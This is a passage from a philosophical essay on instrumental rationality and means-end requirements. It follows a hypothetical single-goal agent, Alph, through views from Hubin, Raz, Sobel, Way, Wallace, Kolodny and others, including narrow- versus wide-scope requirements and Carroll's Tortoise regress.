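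H. L. A. Hart gave a better answer, in which the fundamental law is a "rule of recognition" that supplies the tests other laws must pass. Calling a law valid means that it passes the tests of some legal system, so it is a mistake to ask whether the rule of recognition is itself valid. The rule is law because people accept it. Hart compared it to the metre bar in Paris, then the ultimate standard for measurements in metres. It would be silly to say that we assume, but can never prove, that the bar itself is correct.

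According to Hubin, an agent's ultimate ends play a similar role. An action is "rationally advisable" for her if it stands in the right relation to what she intrinsically values. Her valuing it is just a fact about her, which makes other things advisable without being advisable itself. Gathering stones is Alph's ultimate end, so it is neither advisable nor inadvisable in itself, but fetching the wheelbarrow is advisable for him.

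If Hubin is right, having a reason is just a relation between an action and an end, much as being north of London is a relation between a place and London. Oxford can be north of London even though London is not north of itself, and an end can likewise give us a reason to act even if there is no reason for the end. The claim that ends convey reasons only if there are reasons for the ends seems obvious if we instead picture reasons as something passed from one thing to the next.

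Hubin points out an important difference between the two cases. Hart could say that we normally use "valid" only for questions that arise within a system of rules, but we use "reason" for many other purposes. Hubin claims only that when we talk about an agent's reasons, we are sometimes assessing her actions in relation to what she values.

A critic could point to another difference, which is that the people in Hart's legal system accept a rule about which laws count, while Alph has no attitude to any rule about which actions are advisable, only to gathering stones. Hubin could reply that we can assess Alph's actions by what he values even if he accepts no such rule. But then it is harder to say that we are assessing them from within Alph's own system of norms, because the idea that he should do what serves his ends seems to be ours.

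### What Hubin gives up

Hubin acknowledges that this answer requires us to lower our expectations, just as legal positivists do. In his sense, saying that an agent has a reason to do something means only that the action best promotes her ends. It does not give the action what Allan Gibbard called "a flat, flavorless endorsement".

Hubin's theory implies that people whose fundamental values are those of the Nazi party have reasons to do whatever best promotes those values. He says that he would urge them to act contrary to these reasons. Likewise, we can tell Alph not to kill the farmer in the gateway, even though killing him with a shovel may be advisable for Alph on Hubin's theory.

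Hubin thinks that urging someone not to act on his reasons, odd as it sounds, is similar to something we do with the law. A person can recognise that she has a legal reason to do something and correctly give it no weight in deciding what to do. In the same way, we can advise Alph according to our own values instead of his, and tell him not to kill the farmer because the farmer's life matters. But on Hubin's theory we would not be giving Alph a reason of his own, because sparing the farmer serves nothing Alph values.

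Critics will say that Hubin has established only a standard-relative ought, like the one in "the mother ought to take her son's queen." The original worry was whether Alph's desire has an authority that the standards of good chess may lack, and the comparison with Hart does not seem to show that it does. Hubin even says that judgments about what is advisable do not tell us how to act *simpliciter*, meaning without reference to any particular standpoint.

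Hubin would reply that this is no criticism, because it is all that a claim about an agent's reasons, in his sense, was supposed to mean. It would be unfair to accept his account of what makes an action advisable and then complain that it doesn't show that anyone must do it, just as it would be unfair to accept a positivist's account of what makes a law valid and then complain that valid laws lack the moral authority natural-law theorists give them.

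He can also say that Alph's desire is not just another standard. The mother can stop caring about good chess for an afternoon and still have plenty of reasons for what she does. Alph has no other values from which to question his desire, so he can only judge whether he should follow it by whether doing so will help him gather stones.

But something isn't a good guide just because we have nothing else to go on. A traveller's only guidebook might still send her to the wrong town. Also, people who ask about Alph's reasons may not all mean what Hubin means. Someone who says that the farmer's life gives Alph a reason to wait knows that waiting wouldn't serve his desire, yet she does not seem to be misusing the word "reason".

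If "reason" has two senses, both sides can be right. Hubin shows that, in one familiar sense, Alph can have a reason to fetch the wheelbarrow without having a reason to gather stones, so the grounding objection fails if it is about that sense. It still has force if it is about what counts in favour of an action independently of any standpoint, since Hubin doesn't claim that Alph's desire provides a reason of that kind.

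### The diet

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends a position that sounds stronger than Hubin's. It holds that there are genuine instrumental norms, and that they would exist even if there were no other norms. If an agent wants to achieve something, it may follow from that alone that she ought to take the necessary means.

In the example, a person determined to lose twenty pounds concludes that the only way is to give up chocolate. He can't consistently stay determined to lose the weight while being unwilling to give up chocolate, so if he keeps the goal, he has to want to give it up. But he still feels a strong urge to eat some, so he experiences this necessity as a demand and judges that he ought not to eat it. The demand disappears if he abandons the goal.

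The paper uses this account to answer Korsgaard. Her principle that we have a reason for the means if we have a reason for the end is ambiguous. The reason for the end might be "objective", meaning that it refers to some standard or norm, or only "subjective", in which case it may consist only in the agent's wanting one thing more than another. If a subjective reason is enough, the means-end principle does not depend on any norm about which ends people should pursue.

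This gives Korsgaard's opponents a reply, but it is not clear that it solves the grounding problem. On this view, Alph has a subjective reason to gather stones only in the sense that he wants to gather them more than he wants not to. Quinn would accept that the radio man's behaviour shows such a preference, but would still ask why the preference makes turning on radios sensible.

The paper also distinguishes between kinds of ought. The dieter "technically" ought to avoid chocolate because this is the means to his goal. Prudential oughts depend on the agent's overall happiness, and there are perhaps moral oughts as well. If the diet would make him unhappy for the rest of his life, he prudentially ought to drop it. It would still be true that he technically ought to avoid chocolate if he is to lose the weight, but this would no longer be relevant. So a technical ought seems to be standard-relative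 too.

On this account, the dieter's ought comes partly from his urge to do something else, and Alph has no such urge. If Alph is determined to gather stones and sees that he needs the wheelbarrow, he will normally just want to fetch it. He would then recognise that fetching it is necessary without facing any demand to fetch it. Perhaps he faces such a demand on days when he is mysteriously sluggish, but on his best days, when he goes straight to the wheelbarrow, the account seems to have the odd consequence that there is nothing he ought to do.

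### Raz and the would-be murderer

Raz, a value-based theorist, thinks that ends as such don't give us reasons. He says that a would-be murderer cannot create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. (Creating reasons in this way is known as bootstrapping.) In Raz's view, the murderer has no reason at all to buy the poison, not even a weak one that stronger reasons defeat.

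He also argues that we can have reasons to take means to ends that we don't have. Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, except when his crying disturbs her or she is worried about being prosecuted. It would be absurd to say that she has a reason to feed him but no reason to buy food. She has a reason to buy food because feeding her child is worth doing, whether or not it interests her.

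Raz still thinks our goals can affect what we have reason to do. A stamp collector has a reason to buy a rare stamp, though buying it would probably be pointless for someone who doesn't collect stamps. Running a marathon on 20 August matters a great deal to someone who has set himself to run one every day that month, while for most people it would only be a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. Raz explains such cases by saying that some reasons apply, or become stronger, only for people who have a certain goal. But he adds that a goal can have this effect only if it is worth pursuing.

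On Raz's view, Alph has a reason to fetch the wheelbarrow only if gathering stones is worthwhile and he has made it his goal. He has made it his goal, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how similar it is to stamp collecting. A collector usually enjoys her stamps, learns about them and shows them to her friends. If she just kept putting stamps in an album, without any of this, it would be less obvious that she had a reason to buy another one.

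Raz's view gives the right answer about Annabel, and it explains why the murderer's plan doesn't count in favour of poison. But Raz says he won't argue directly that ends are not reasons. He relies on cases like the murderer's and then tries to explain why we are tempted to think that ends are reasons. This may not persuade a desire-based theorist who accepts that the murderer has a reason and says only that everyone else has good reason to stop him. She will also deny that Annabel has a reason to buy food unless buying it serves something Annabel cares about, which seems only to restate the disagreement.

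### Sobel's reply to Raz

Failing to take the means to an end seems irrational even when the end is bad. Raz explains this by saying that the person's mental capacities are not working properly. But he denies that there is a special kind of irrationality concerned with means and ends. Weakness of will can stop a teacher from writing the detailed comments he knows his students need, but it can also stop him from caring about his teaching when he thinks he should. Dithering can make someone miss a chance to achieve her ends, or keep her from adopting an end she knows she should. Since the same faults affect our choice of both ends and means, Raz concludes that instrumental rationality is a myth.

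David Sobel (2005) criticises this argument in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*. He points out that Raz's examples may involve means and ends. If the ditherer wants not to waste time, for example, her failure to adopt an end frustrates an end she already has. Even if the examples work, Sobel thinks we could broaden the idea of instrumental rationality to include failures to take our own advice about which ends to adopt. He suggests this would be a less surprising change to the concept than abandoning it.

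He also compares his distinction to the one between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. We can agree that someone has failed to follow her own view of what to do without agreeing about what is worth doing, just as we can agree that an argument is valid without agreeing about its premises. So failing to follow one's own view may be a distinctive kind of mistake, even if it isn't limited to means and ends.

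Alph cannot make the mistakes in Raz's examples, because he has no opinions about which ends he should adopt. When he fails by his own standards, it is always by not taking the means to his end. This suggests that we can understand his failure without first understanding what it would be to adopt an end for good reasons. It doesn't refute Raz, since the capacity that fails in Alph could be the one other people use to adopt ends as well.

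Sobel says that Raz's arguments do not undermine desire-based theories like his own, on which an agent's reasons depend on her contingent concerns. Such theories are about what there is reason to do, not about whether someone's mind is working properly. They also need not imply that adopting an end always creates a reason. Sobel notes that this would make it impossible to adopt an end one had no reason to adopt, and many desire-based theorists avoid this by asking what the agent would want if she were much better informed. Someone might take up the violin, for instance, but would lose all interest if she knew what practising was like. Alph already knows about stones, though, and nothing in Fyfe's description suggests that learning more would change what he wants. On such a theory he therefore has a reason to gather them, and Quinn can ask why his desire should count for more just because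 it would survive further information.

In Sobel's best case against Raz, you decide to go to a party even though you think it would be crazy to go. If you are going, you really should take some beer, but you forget. Sobel thinks you have made a practical mistake. Raz cannot explain the mistake by saying that you failed to promote something valuable, because the party may not be worth going to. He also cannot easily say that you failed to pursue what you believed to be valuable, because you thought going was a bad idea. Sobel suggests that Raz might say you were treating the party as if it were valuable when you decided to go.

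That reply is harder to apply to Alph, who moves stones without treating them as valuable in any obvious sense. But if forgetting the beer is a mistake regardless of whether the party is worthwhile or you think it is, then Alph may be making the same kind of mistake when he sets off to gather stones without the wheelbarrow he knows he needs. He could be making it even if Raz is right that he has no reason to gather stones.

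## Does the agent have to take the means, or only to be consistent?

If Alph sets off without the wheelbarrow he knows he needs, his attitudes do not fit together. He intends to gather stones, he believes he will gather them only if he intends to fetch the wheelbarrow, and he doesn't intend to fetch it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable agreement that anyone in this state breaks some requirement, but much less about what it is. Alph may have to intend to fetch the wheelbarrow, or he may only have to change one of the three attitudes, no matter which.

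An agent is incoherent in this way only if she believes that she has to intend the means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that she can't do so without causing pain, but she need not intend the pain, because she will pull the tooth whether she intends the pain or not. She does have to intend to use her instruments. An agent may also be able to leave the intention for later. Raz says that he could intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years, have no intention about how to do it, and be perfectly rational. So if Alph lies in bed thinking about tomorrow's stones, he need not intend anything about the wheelbarrow yet. He becomes incoherent when he believes that he has to form the intention now and still does not form it.

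### The ruler and his rival

A ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If everyone ought to intend what they believe they must intend to achieve their ends, the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival. He ought to intend this only because he has decided to stay in power. Raz objected to this kind of bootstrapping in the case of the would-be murderer, but here the decision produces an "ought" and not just a reason.

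Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that the principle becomes too weak if we revise it so that the ruler has only some reason to intend the murder. Someone at a fair intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes she has to stand in line for it, but does not intend to stand in line. Something has definitely gone wrong with her, yet there is usually nothing wrong with failing to intend something one has merely some reason to intend.

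Another way to avoid bootstrapping is to ignore the intention and derive the reason for the means from whatever reasons support the end. White argues in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (2020) that such theories have unacceptable implications when an agent could rationally choose any of several options. If the east and west fields are equally good and each has its own gate, whatever supports opening one gate supports opening the other just as strongly. But once Alph has decided on the east field, he goes wrong by leaving the east gate shut and not by leaving the west gate shut. So his intention seems to make a difference, even if it does not give him a reason.

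### Narrow and wide scope

Many philosophers think that the bootstrapping comes from putting the "ought" in the wrong place. Let *E* stand for "the agent intends the end", *B* for "she believes that she will achieve it only if she intends the means", *M* for "she intends the means", and *O* for "she ought to see to it that". The two versions of the requirement are then:

- **Narrow scope:** (*E* and *B*) → *O*(*M*)
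- **Wide scope:** *O*((*E* and *B*) → *M*)

The arrow means "if … then", and the conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. On the narrow-scope version, an agent who has the intention and the belief ought to intend the means. On the wide-scope version, she ought to do at least one of three things: give up the end, give up the belief, or intend the means. We could also write the wide-scope version as *O*(not-*E* or not-*B* or *M*).

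The wide-scope version does not require the ruler to intend a murder, because he can comply by giving up his ambition. It is still strict, because if he keeps both the ambition and the belief but does not intend the murder, he breaks the requirement.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, compares this with the way logic bears on belief. Suppose Alph believes that the gate is open, and also that if the gate is open, the farmer is in the field. It follows logically that the farmer is in the field, but not that Alph ought to believe it. If he can see that the field is empty, he should instead give up one of the two beliefs he started with.

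Critics object that the wide-scope version treats all three ways of complying alike. The ruler could comply by persuading himself, against all the evidence, that he will keep his throne without harming his rival, which seems less rational than giving up the throne. Even giving up the throne seems more like escaping the requirement than meeting it. A defender can reply to the first point that a ruler who ignores evidence breaks a different requirement, one about belief. The second point is harder to assess, because it is not obvious why escaping a requirement by changing one's mind is worse than meeting it.

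### An end that cannot be given up

An agent with only one goal might still lose it. A pill or a blow on the head, for example, might rid Alph of his. But suppose that nothing he can do would make him give up his intention to gather stones. Suppose also that he sees a closed gate in a high wall and cannot help believing that he will reach the stones only if he intends to open it. Then he can satisfy the wide-scope requirement only by intending to open the gate.

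It may seem to follow that he ought to intend to open it. The requirement alone does not imply this. If the ruler could give up his ambition but stubbornly refuses to, it doesn't follow that he ought to intend the murder, because he could still comply in another way. Alph's case is different because he has no other way. The argument about him goes like this:

1. Alph ought to give up the end, give up the belief, or intend to open the gate.
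2. He cannot give up the end or the belief.
3. So intending to open the gate is a necessary means to doing what he ought to do.
4. If an agent ought to do something, she ought to take any necessary means to it.
5. So Alph ought to intend to open the gate.

The fourth step is Ought Necessity, one of the transmission principles from earlier. By this principle, if *O*(*p*), and the agent can bring about *p* only by bringing about *q*, then *O*(*q*).

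This argument gives doubtful support to the view that a goal can generate an "ought", because it also applies to bad goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives the same argument for a ruler who cannot change his intention or his belief, and the conclusion is that he ought to intend to kill his rival. Way discusses a milder case from Kieran Setiya, in which a man is psychologically incapable of giving up his intention to smoke. Since he has to buy cigarettes to smoke, he apparently ought to intend to buy them, even if he ought not to smoke.

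Bootstrapping therefore returns in an odd form. A ruler whose ambition requires a murder ought to intend it if he cannot give up the ambition, but need not if he can. If we accept Ought Necessity, the narrow-scope and wide-scope versions have the same implications for Alph when his only end is fixed and he cannot change his beliefs about how to achieve it. Both then imply that he ought to intend to kill the farmer if the farmer will never leave the only gateway.

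### Can we stop the argument?

One could reject Ought Necessity, which the case of Professor Procrastinate already gave us some reason to doubt. But Way points out that this doesn't help with the smoker, because intending to buy cigarettes is both necessary and sufficient for him to satisfy the wide-scope requirement. If we restricted the principle to necessary and sufficient means, it would no longer apply to Procrastinate, who probably won't write the review even if he accepts, but it would still imply that the smoker ought to intend to buy cigarettes.

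Michael Bratman rejects the first step instead. He thinks we have a reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing ourselves, which is worth doing. Someone who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent about it. On this view, we would not have to tell the ruler to intend a murder. Alph would also have no reason of this kind to be coherent about the only thing he cares about.

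The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for Bratman's reply. First, the ruler still seems irrational if he keeps his end and does not intend the means, so Bratman has to accept that people sometimes have no reason to be rational. Second, a ruler might not know that his ambition is unalterable. If he thinks carefully about whether to keep it and decides on the murder, he does seem to be governing himself, and then he has a reason to be coherent after all, with the same consequence as before.

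Way's own answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason for an attitude. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, you will win a million dollars if you intend to drink an unpleasant toxin. The prize is a benefit of having the intention, so Way calls it a "state-given" reason. The fact that the toxin would make you sick is an "object-given" reason against the intention, because it concerns the drinking. Way thinks the reason to be coherent is object-given. If we ask why someone should either intend to stand in line or give up the ride, the natural answer is that she has to stand in line to ride, not that having coherent attitudes would benefit her.

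He argues that state-given reasons transmit to means and object-given reasons do not. A parallel with belief makes this plausible. Suppose Alph has excellent evidence that it will rain, but can bring himself to believe it only by first believing that the farmer is a wizard. His evidence about the rain is not evidence that the farmer is a wizard. Similarly, the reason for Alph to have a coherent set of attitudes may not be a reason for the one attitude that would make them coherent. If so, we can't infer that the ruler ought to intend the murder, but we can't infer that Alph ought to intend to open the gate either.

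Broome now claims only that *rationality* requires us to intend the means or drop the end, and he leaves open whether we have any reason to do what rationality requires. Ought Necessity then doesn't apply, because this claim isn't about what we ought to do. Alph will be irrational unless he intends to open the gate, but whether he ought to intend it is a separate question. Way finds this unsatisfying because it would be very puzzling if rational decisions had nothing to do with reasons even when the agent knows all the facts. Still, Broome's view explains the ruler's case well, since we can call the ruler irrational for not planning the murder without suggesting that he should plan it.

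Raz objects to the wide-scope "ought" in a way that doesn't depend on anyone being stuck with an end. By his facilitative principle, if we have a reason to do A or B, we have a reason to do A and a reason to do B. So if the ruler has a reason to be coherent, he has a reason to give up his ambition and a reason to intend the murder. Raz concludes that there is no such reason. But he also argued, against Broome, that you might have a reason to kill yourself to avoid feeling hungry. If so, a wide-scoper can say that the ruler likewise has a reason to intend the murder, but that the reasons against it massively outweigh it.

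### Proper functioning

Even if we cannot show that Alph ought to be coherent, we may be able to explain what is wrong with him when he isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, Stephen Darwall holds that an agent who fails to take the means can violate a separate requirement of coherence without failing to respond to reasons. This leaves open what sort of requirement that is.

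Raz sees irrationality as a malfunction. In his reply to critics, he explains why a capacity can be valuable even though we have no reason to use it well on a particular occasion. Hearing is valuable, but it doesn't follow that hearing every sound is. We can have reasons to listen, but not reasons to hear, because hearing isn't something we decide to do. Raz thinks rationality is similar. Being rational about the means to a murder has no value, even though a murderer who bungles them may be malfunctioning.

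He also gives the example of John, who needs milk for his baby and can get it only by going to the shop. John's reason to go is that going will get him the milk. It would be odd to say that he should go to avoid being irrational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that incoherence seems to call for a response, whereas a malfunction need not. When we notice that we intend an end but not the means, we feel some pressure to change our minds. Raz could say that a working mind produces this pressure, just as a working ear picks up sounds. But people also advise one another to be coherent, and the point of that advice is harder to see if they are only describing a fault.

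Alph can malfunction without having beliefs about reasons, but it is hard to say what he is malfunctioning at. Raz describes rationality as a capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. If gathering stones is worthless, Alph misses no reason by leaving the wheelbarrow behind. Raz can say that people who fail to take the means to worthless ends still malfunction, because they would use the same capacity to respond to reasons if they had better ends. But it isn't clear that Alph has that capacity, since he may only be able to find ways of reaching stones. We could judge how well he does that, but our standard would then come from the way he is built, which is not quite Raz's account.

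### The agent's own opinion

Niko Kolodny explains the pressure to be coherent by what the agent already believes. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, someone who is incoherent in this way is in a position to know that she ought to change one of her attitudes, so she should form a view about which one. If she decides that she has most reason to intend the means, she will feel that she must. When we tell her that rationality requires this, we are only pointing out what she thinks she has reason to do. She may be wrong about that, so the authority of the requirement is only apparent.

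This fits the rollercoaster example well. The woman at the fair presumably has a view on whether the ride is worth the wait, and telling her to make up her mind reminds her to act on that view.

Kolodny's account works less well for a woman who intends to kill her boss, knows that she ought to give up this intention, and then decides to poison the office coffee because she believes this is necessary for the killing. She acts against her own opinion about her reasons. Yet she now satisfies a requirement she was breaking before, since she intends the means to her end, and Kolodny's account doesn't explain what that requirement is.

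It also doesn't apply to Alph as Fyfe describes him. Alph has beliefs about stones but none about reasons, so he feels no pressure of this kind when he leaves the wheelbarrow behind. One could say he ought to form an opinion about what he has reason to do, but he may not even have the concept of a reason. Kolodny might accept that Alph is under no requirement and say that we only imagine one because in his place we would have an opinion about our reasons. That is possible, but Alph still seems to have made a mistake by his own lights, even though he has no beliefs about reasons.

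### Wallace's derivation

Wallace starts with people who pursue ends they disapprove of. A man decides, against his better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, and cleverly finds the one shop that will sell it. If he knew about the shop and didn't go, he would be irrational in a way that has nothing to do with whether he approves of drinking rum. So, unlike Kolodny, Wallace looks for a requirement that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of his reasons.

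Wallace derives it from requirements on belief. He assumes that nobody can intend to do something without believing that it is possible. Suppose Alph intends to gather stones and does not intend to open the gate. He then has three beliefs:

1. It is possible that I will gather stones.
2. It is possible that I will gather stones only if I intend to open the gate.
3. I do not intend to open the gate.

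These cannot all be true. Alph can restore consistency by intending to open the gate, since he will then no longer believe that he doesn't intend to. He can also stop intending to gather stones, or stop believing that he needs to open the gate to gather them. The requirement is therefore wide-scope, and it gives Alph no reason to gather stones or open the gate.

Alph has the third belief only if he knows what he intends. Someone might absent-mindedly believe he intends to open the gate when he doesn't. His beliefs would then be consistent, but he still wouldn't intend the means. Wallace answers that people can normally tell easily what they intend, so it is irrational to stay wrong about it for long. He adds that if an intention were entirely unconscious, it wouldn't seem irrational to ignore the means to it.

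The assumption about possibility is also open to doubt. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who is certain that he will break down under torture but is determined not to. If he really intends not to break down, people can intend what they regard as impossible. More generally, Raz thinks that the only thing wrong with contradictory beliefs is that at least one of them is false. If he is right, a requirement of consistency among beliefs may need as much explaining as the requirement Wallace derives from it.

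This account can apply to an agent with no beliefs about reasons, but Alph needs beliefs about what is possible and what he himself intends, as well as beliefs about stones and gates. We can give him these without giving him a second goal.

John Brunero's proposal requires even less. If Alph intends to gather stones, believes that he will do so only if he intends to open the gate, and doesn't intend to open it, then either his belief is false or his intention will fail. One of his attitudes must therefore fail by its own standard, whether or not he knows what he intends. The proposal identifies a defect in Alph's state of mind using only the attitudes he already has. But it doesn't explain why he should mind the defect, beyond the fact that he may not get his stones.

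### Wanting a BMW

So far we have assumed that Alph intends to gather stones, but Fyfe says only that he desires to. As we saw, someone can coherently want a BMW without intending to take the job that would pay for it. Wallace thinks the same is true of any end, however strongly the agent wants it.

Way's entry on instrumental rationality for the Routledge Encyclopedia gives a good reason for treating desires and intentions differently. If you want to finish a paper tonight and also want to see the last showing of a film, but can't do both, you will fail to take the means to something you want. That is no fault of yours, though it would be a fault to *intend* to do both.

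But this explanation depends on having more than one desire, and Alph has no competing desire, such as to see a film. If he wants to gather stones, knows how to, and still does not intend to do anything, we cannot excuse him by saying that he had to disappoint one desire or another. So even if people in general may want an end without intending the means, it is harder to say this about Alph.

There might also be a requirement on desires themselves, that anyone who wants an end and believes that something is a means to it must either want the means or give up the desire or the belief. The person who wants a BMW can easily satisfy this by wanting the job for the sake of the car, even if he wants much more to keep his afternoons free. He would break the requirement only if he still wanted the car and believed the job would get it for him, but had no desire at all for the job, which does seem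 a little irrational.

Such a requirement could apply even when the agent has nothing to decide. Suppose the farmer is about to build over the last stony field, and Alph can do nothing to stop him. If Alph doesn't care whether the farmer goes ahead, Alph's attitudes don't fit together, even though there may be nothing wrong with his intentions.

Michael Smith and others think that wanting a means is just wanting the end and believing that the means will help bring it about, provided the desire and the belief are suitably connected. On this view, it isn't a separate attitude. But a desire for a means can outlast the belief behind it. Alph might want to go to the shed because the wheelbarrow is there, then hear that it has been moved, and still want to go until he connects the news with his plan. In the meantime, he wants to do something that he no longer believes will help him gather stones.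 He doesn't want to go there for its own sake either, since he will lose the desire as soon as he makes the connection.

Nobody has to want every possible means to everything she wants, because there are far too many. The requirement more plausibly applies only to means the agent has noticed, though she can't satisfy it by choosing not to notice them. It should also start from ultimate desires. Alph wants a new wheelbarrow only for the sake of gathering, so he need not want to spend ten years working for a cartwright to get one.

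Terrible means are more of a problem. Suppose you want a bigger house and realize that you could inherit one by killing your father. A defender can say that you must want to kill him, but that this desire should be so faint compared with your desires not to that mentioning it would be misleading. She can also say that you could stop wanting a bigger house. Neither answer works for Alph once he notices that he could use a shovel to clear the farmer out of the gateway. He has no other desires that weigh against using it, and if he cannot stop wanting to gather stones, he can be coherent only by wanting to use the shovel.

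Wanting to fetch the wheelbarrow is still not intending to fetch it, so we would need a further requirement, perhaps that people intend to do what they most want to do and believe they can do. Alph would have no competing desire, so if he wants to gather stones, the two requirements together would mean that he has to intend to fetch the wheelbarrow, whether or not he has any reason to gather stones. Likewise, if Quinn's radio man really does want to turn on radios, he would have to intend to cross the room and turn one on.

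## Is the means-end principle itself something more than a goal?

If Alph wanted to collect shells instead of stones, he would have to take the means to that instead. So the demand to take the means doesn't seem to come from any particular desire, and rationalists such as Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard have used this against desire-based theories. As Finlay presents it in *Against All Reason?*, their challenge goes roughly like this:

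1. Every agent ought to take the means to her ends, whatever they are.
2. So this "ought" does not depend on her having any particular desire.
3. So at least one norm does not come from desire.
4. So desire-based theorists have no principled ground for denying that there could be others, including moral ones.

Hardly anyone wants to reject the first step. Jollimore, in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (2005), observes that philosophers commonly doubt whether we have any reason to do what morality requires, but very few doubt that we have reason to take effective steps towards our own ends. They treat the second kind of reason as "automatic". Hubin, in *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999), notes that most opponents of the Humean view have argued as if they bore the burden of proof. If the challenge works, Humeans have been relying on the kind of norm they find mysterious.

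A desire-based theorist can reply that the third step doesn't follow from the second. A ticket for any seat gets you into a theatre, but you can't get in without one. In the same way, Alph's "ought" may depend on his desire for stones, even though he would have had a different "ought" if he had wanted shells. But the theatre made the rule that ticket-holders may enter, so the rule doesn't depend on anyone's ticket. The rationalist will ask what the corresponding rule, that people ought to take the means to their ends, depends on. Someone who thinks all reasons come from desires may be tempted to answer that it depends on a further desire.

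### Achilles and the Tortoise

The trouble with this answer resembles a puzzle about logic in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle:

- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise accepts premises *A* and *B*, and Achilles wants him to accept the conclusion, *Z*, that two sides of a triangle are equal. The Tortoise declines, so Achilles gets him to accept a third claim, *C*, that if *A* and *B* are true, *Z* must be true. The Tortoise has Achilles write this down as another premise, but he still doesn't accept *Z*. Achilles then offers *D*, that if *A*, *B* and *C* are true, *Z* must be true. The Tortoise accepts *D* too, but still not *Z*, and they could go on like this forever.

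*A* and *B* already entail *Z*, so *C* does not make the argument any stronger. Pointing out *C* might help someone who hadn't noticed that *Z* follows, but the Tortoise has noticed and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Adding *C* as a premise doesn't help him, because he would still have to infer *Z* from *A*, *B* and *C*.

The Tortoise could give up *A* or *B* if he had evidence against *Z*. But Carroll's puzzle remains even if he has no such evidence and should believe *Z*.

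### A desire to take the means

Suppose now that Alph wants to gather stones and believes he needs the wheelbarrow, but isn't moved to fetch it. He isn't tired or distracted. He simply never takes the means to anything. (Some would say that he cannot then want to gather stones, but let us suppose for now that he can.)

We might give Alph a second desire, to take the means to whatever he desires. Fetching the wheelbarrow would satisfy this desire as well as help him gather stones. He would then want to take the means and believe that fetching the wheelbarrow is a way of doing so. But he would still have to go from that desire and belief to fetching it, and he never takes that kind of step. A third desire, to do whatever the second one requires, would leave him with the same problem.

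One could object that fetching the wheelbarrow is itself taking the means to Alph's desire, not a cause of his taking them, so there is no gap between wanting to take the means and being moved to fetch the wheelbarrow. But a part of an end is also a means to it. If someone could want to play a sonata and yet be unmoved to play any of its measures, Alph could want to take the means and yet be unmoved to fetch the wheelbarrow.

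The extra desire could help someone who takes the means to most of her ends but neglects one, such as filing her tax return. She might file it if she also wants not to be the kind of person who neglects things. The desire helps her because she already takes the means to satisfying it, so it would not help an agent who takes no means at all. An agent who reliably takes the means to her ends does not need it.

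Such a desire may also have odd effects. If Alph wanted for its own sake to take the means to his desires, he might leave the wheelbarrow in the shed each evening so that he would have to fetch it in the morning. Finlay notes that even if everybody had such a desire, perhaps because of evolution, this would be a contingent fact about us. People who accept the means-end principle do not think it would stop applying to someone who lacked the desire.

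### What does the regress show?

Railton's *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (1997) uses the comparison with belief to argue that even an instrumentalist needs something non-hypothetical, something that doesn't depend on the ends an agent happens to have. Someone who has an end already gives it some weight in deciding what to do, without needing to adopt a rule or a second end that makes it count. On this view, we were wrong to suppose that Alph could want to gather stones without being moved to take any means to it.

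The objection is that this establishes who has ends, but not what they have reason to do. If Alph gives no weight to gathering stones, then on this view he doesn't have that end, so he hasn't neglected anything. If he does give it weight, we can still ask whether he has any reason to, as Quinn did about the man who turns on radios.

James Dreier, in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997), draws a lesson more favourable to desire-based theories. If Alph sees no reason to obey a rule against killing farmers, we could give him one, by his own lights, by giving him a desire to obey it. We cannot do this for the means-end principle, because a desire to follow it gives a reason only to someone to whom it already applies. Dreier therefore agrees with the rationalists that the principle does not rest on desire. But he thinks it is special in this respect, because without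 it no desire could give an agent a reason to do anything. He concludes that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental.

This would stop the rationalists' challenge at its last step. But the difference Dreier describes shows only that we *can* give someone a reason to be moral by way of a desire, not that she had no such reason before. The same argument about belief would imply that logic is the only ultimate source of reasons for belief, since we could give someone who ignores scientific evidence a premise telling her to trust it, whereas no premise would help the Tortoise. Few people would accept that conclusion. Jollimore similarly thinks we might call someone who rejects the findings of science unreasonable, even if it would be a stretch to call her irrational, and that we might regard someone who rejects moral reasons in the same way. He adds that purely formal methods of reasoning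 need material they cannot supply themselves.

Korsgaard uses the regress to argue against realists, who think that the principle is a truth about reasons that we can discover and then apply. She criticised this view in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* and returned to it in *Self-Constitution* (2009). If the principle were a piece of knowledge, an agent who had it would still need to apply it to her own case. If applying it required a second piece of knowledge, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on, as with the Tortoise. Korsgaard concludes that following the principle must be part of what it is to will an end.

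A realist can accept that Alph needs more than knowledge. She can say he also needs the ability to respond to the reasons he knows about, which is different from knowing a further truth. Similarly, *A* and *B* entail *Z* whether or not the Tortoise can draw the inference. So the regress counts against realists who think that knowing a truth about reasons is enough to move us, but other realists can hold that the truth and the ability to respond to it are separate.

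All three philosophers can agree that an agent needs something besides goals and beliefs, at least if we think of goals as items on a list. But the extra thing might only be an ability. A dog that digs under a fence to reach a bone has this ability, which we imagined Alph to lack, and the dog presumably accepts no principle about means and ends. So the regress does not show that the dog, or Alph, is subject to a norm.

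### Finlay's two tests

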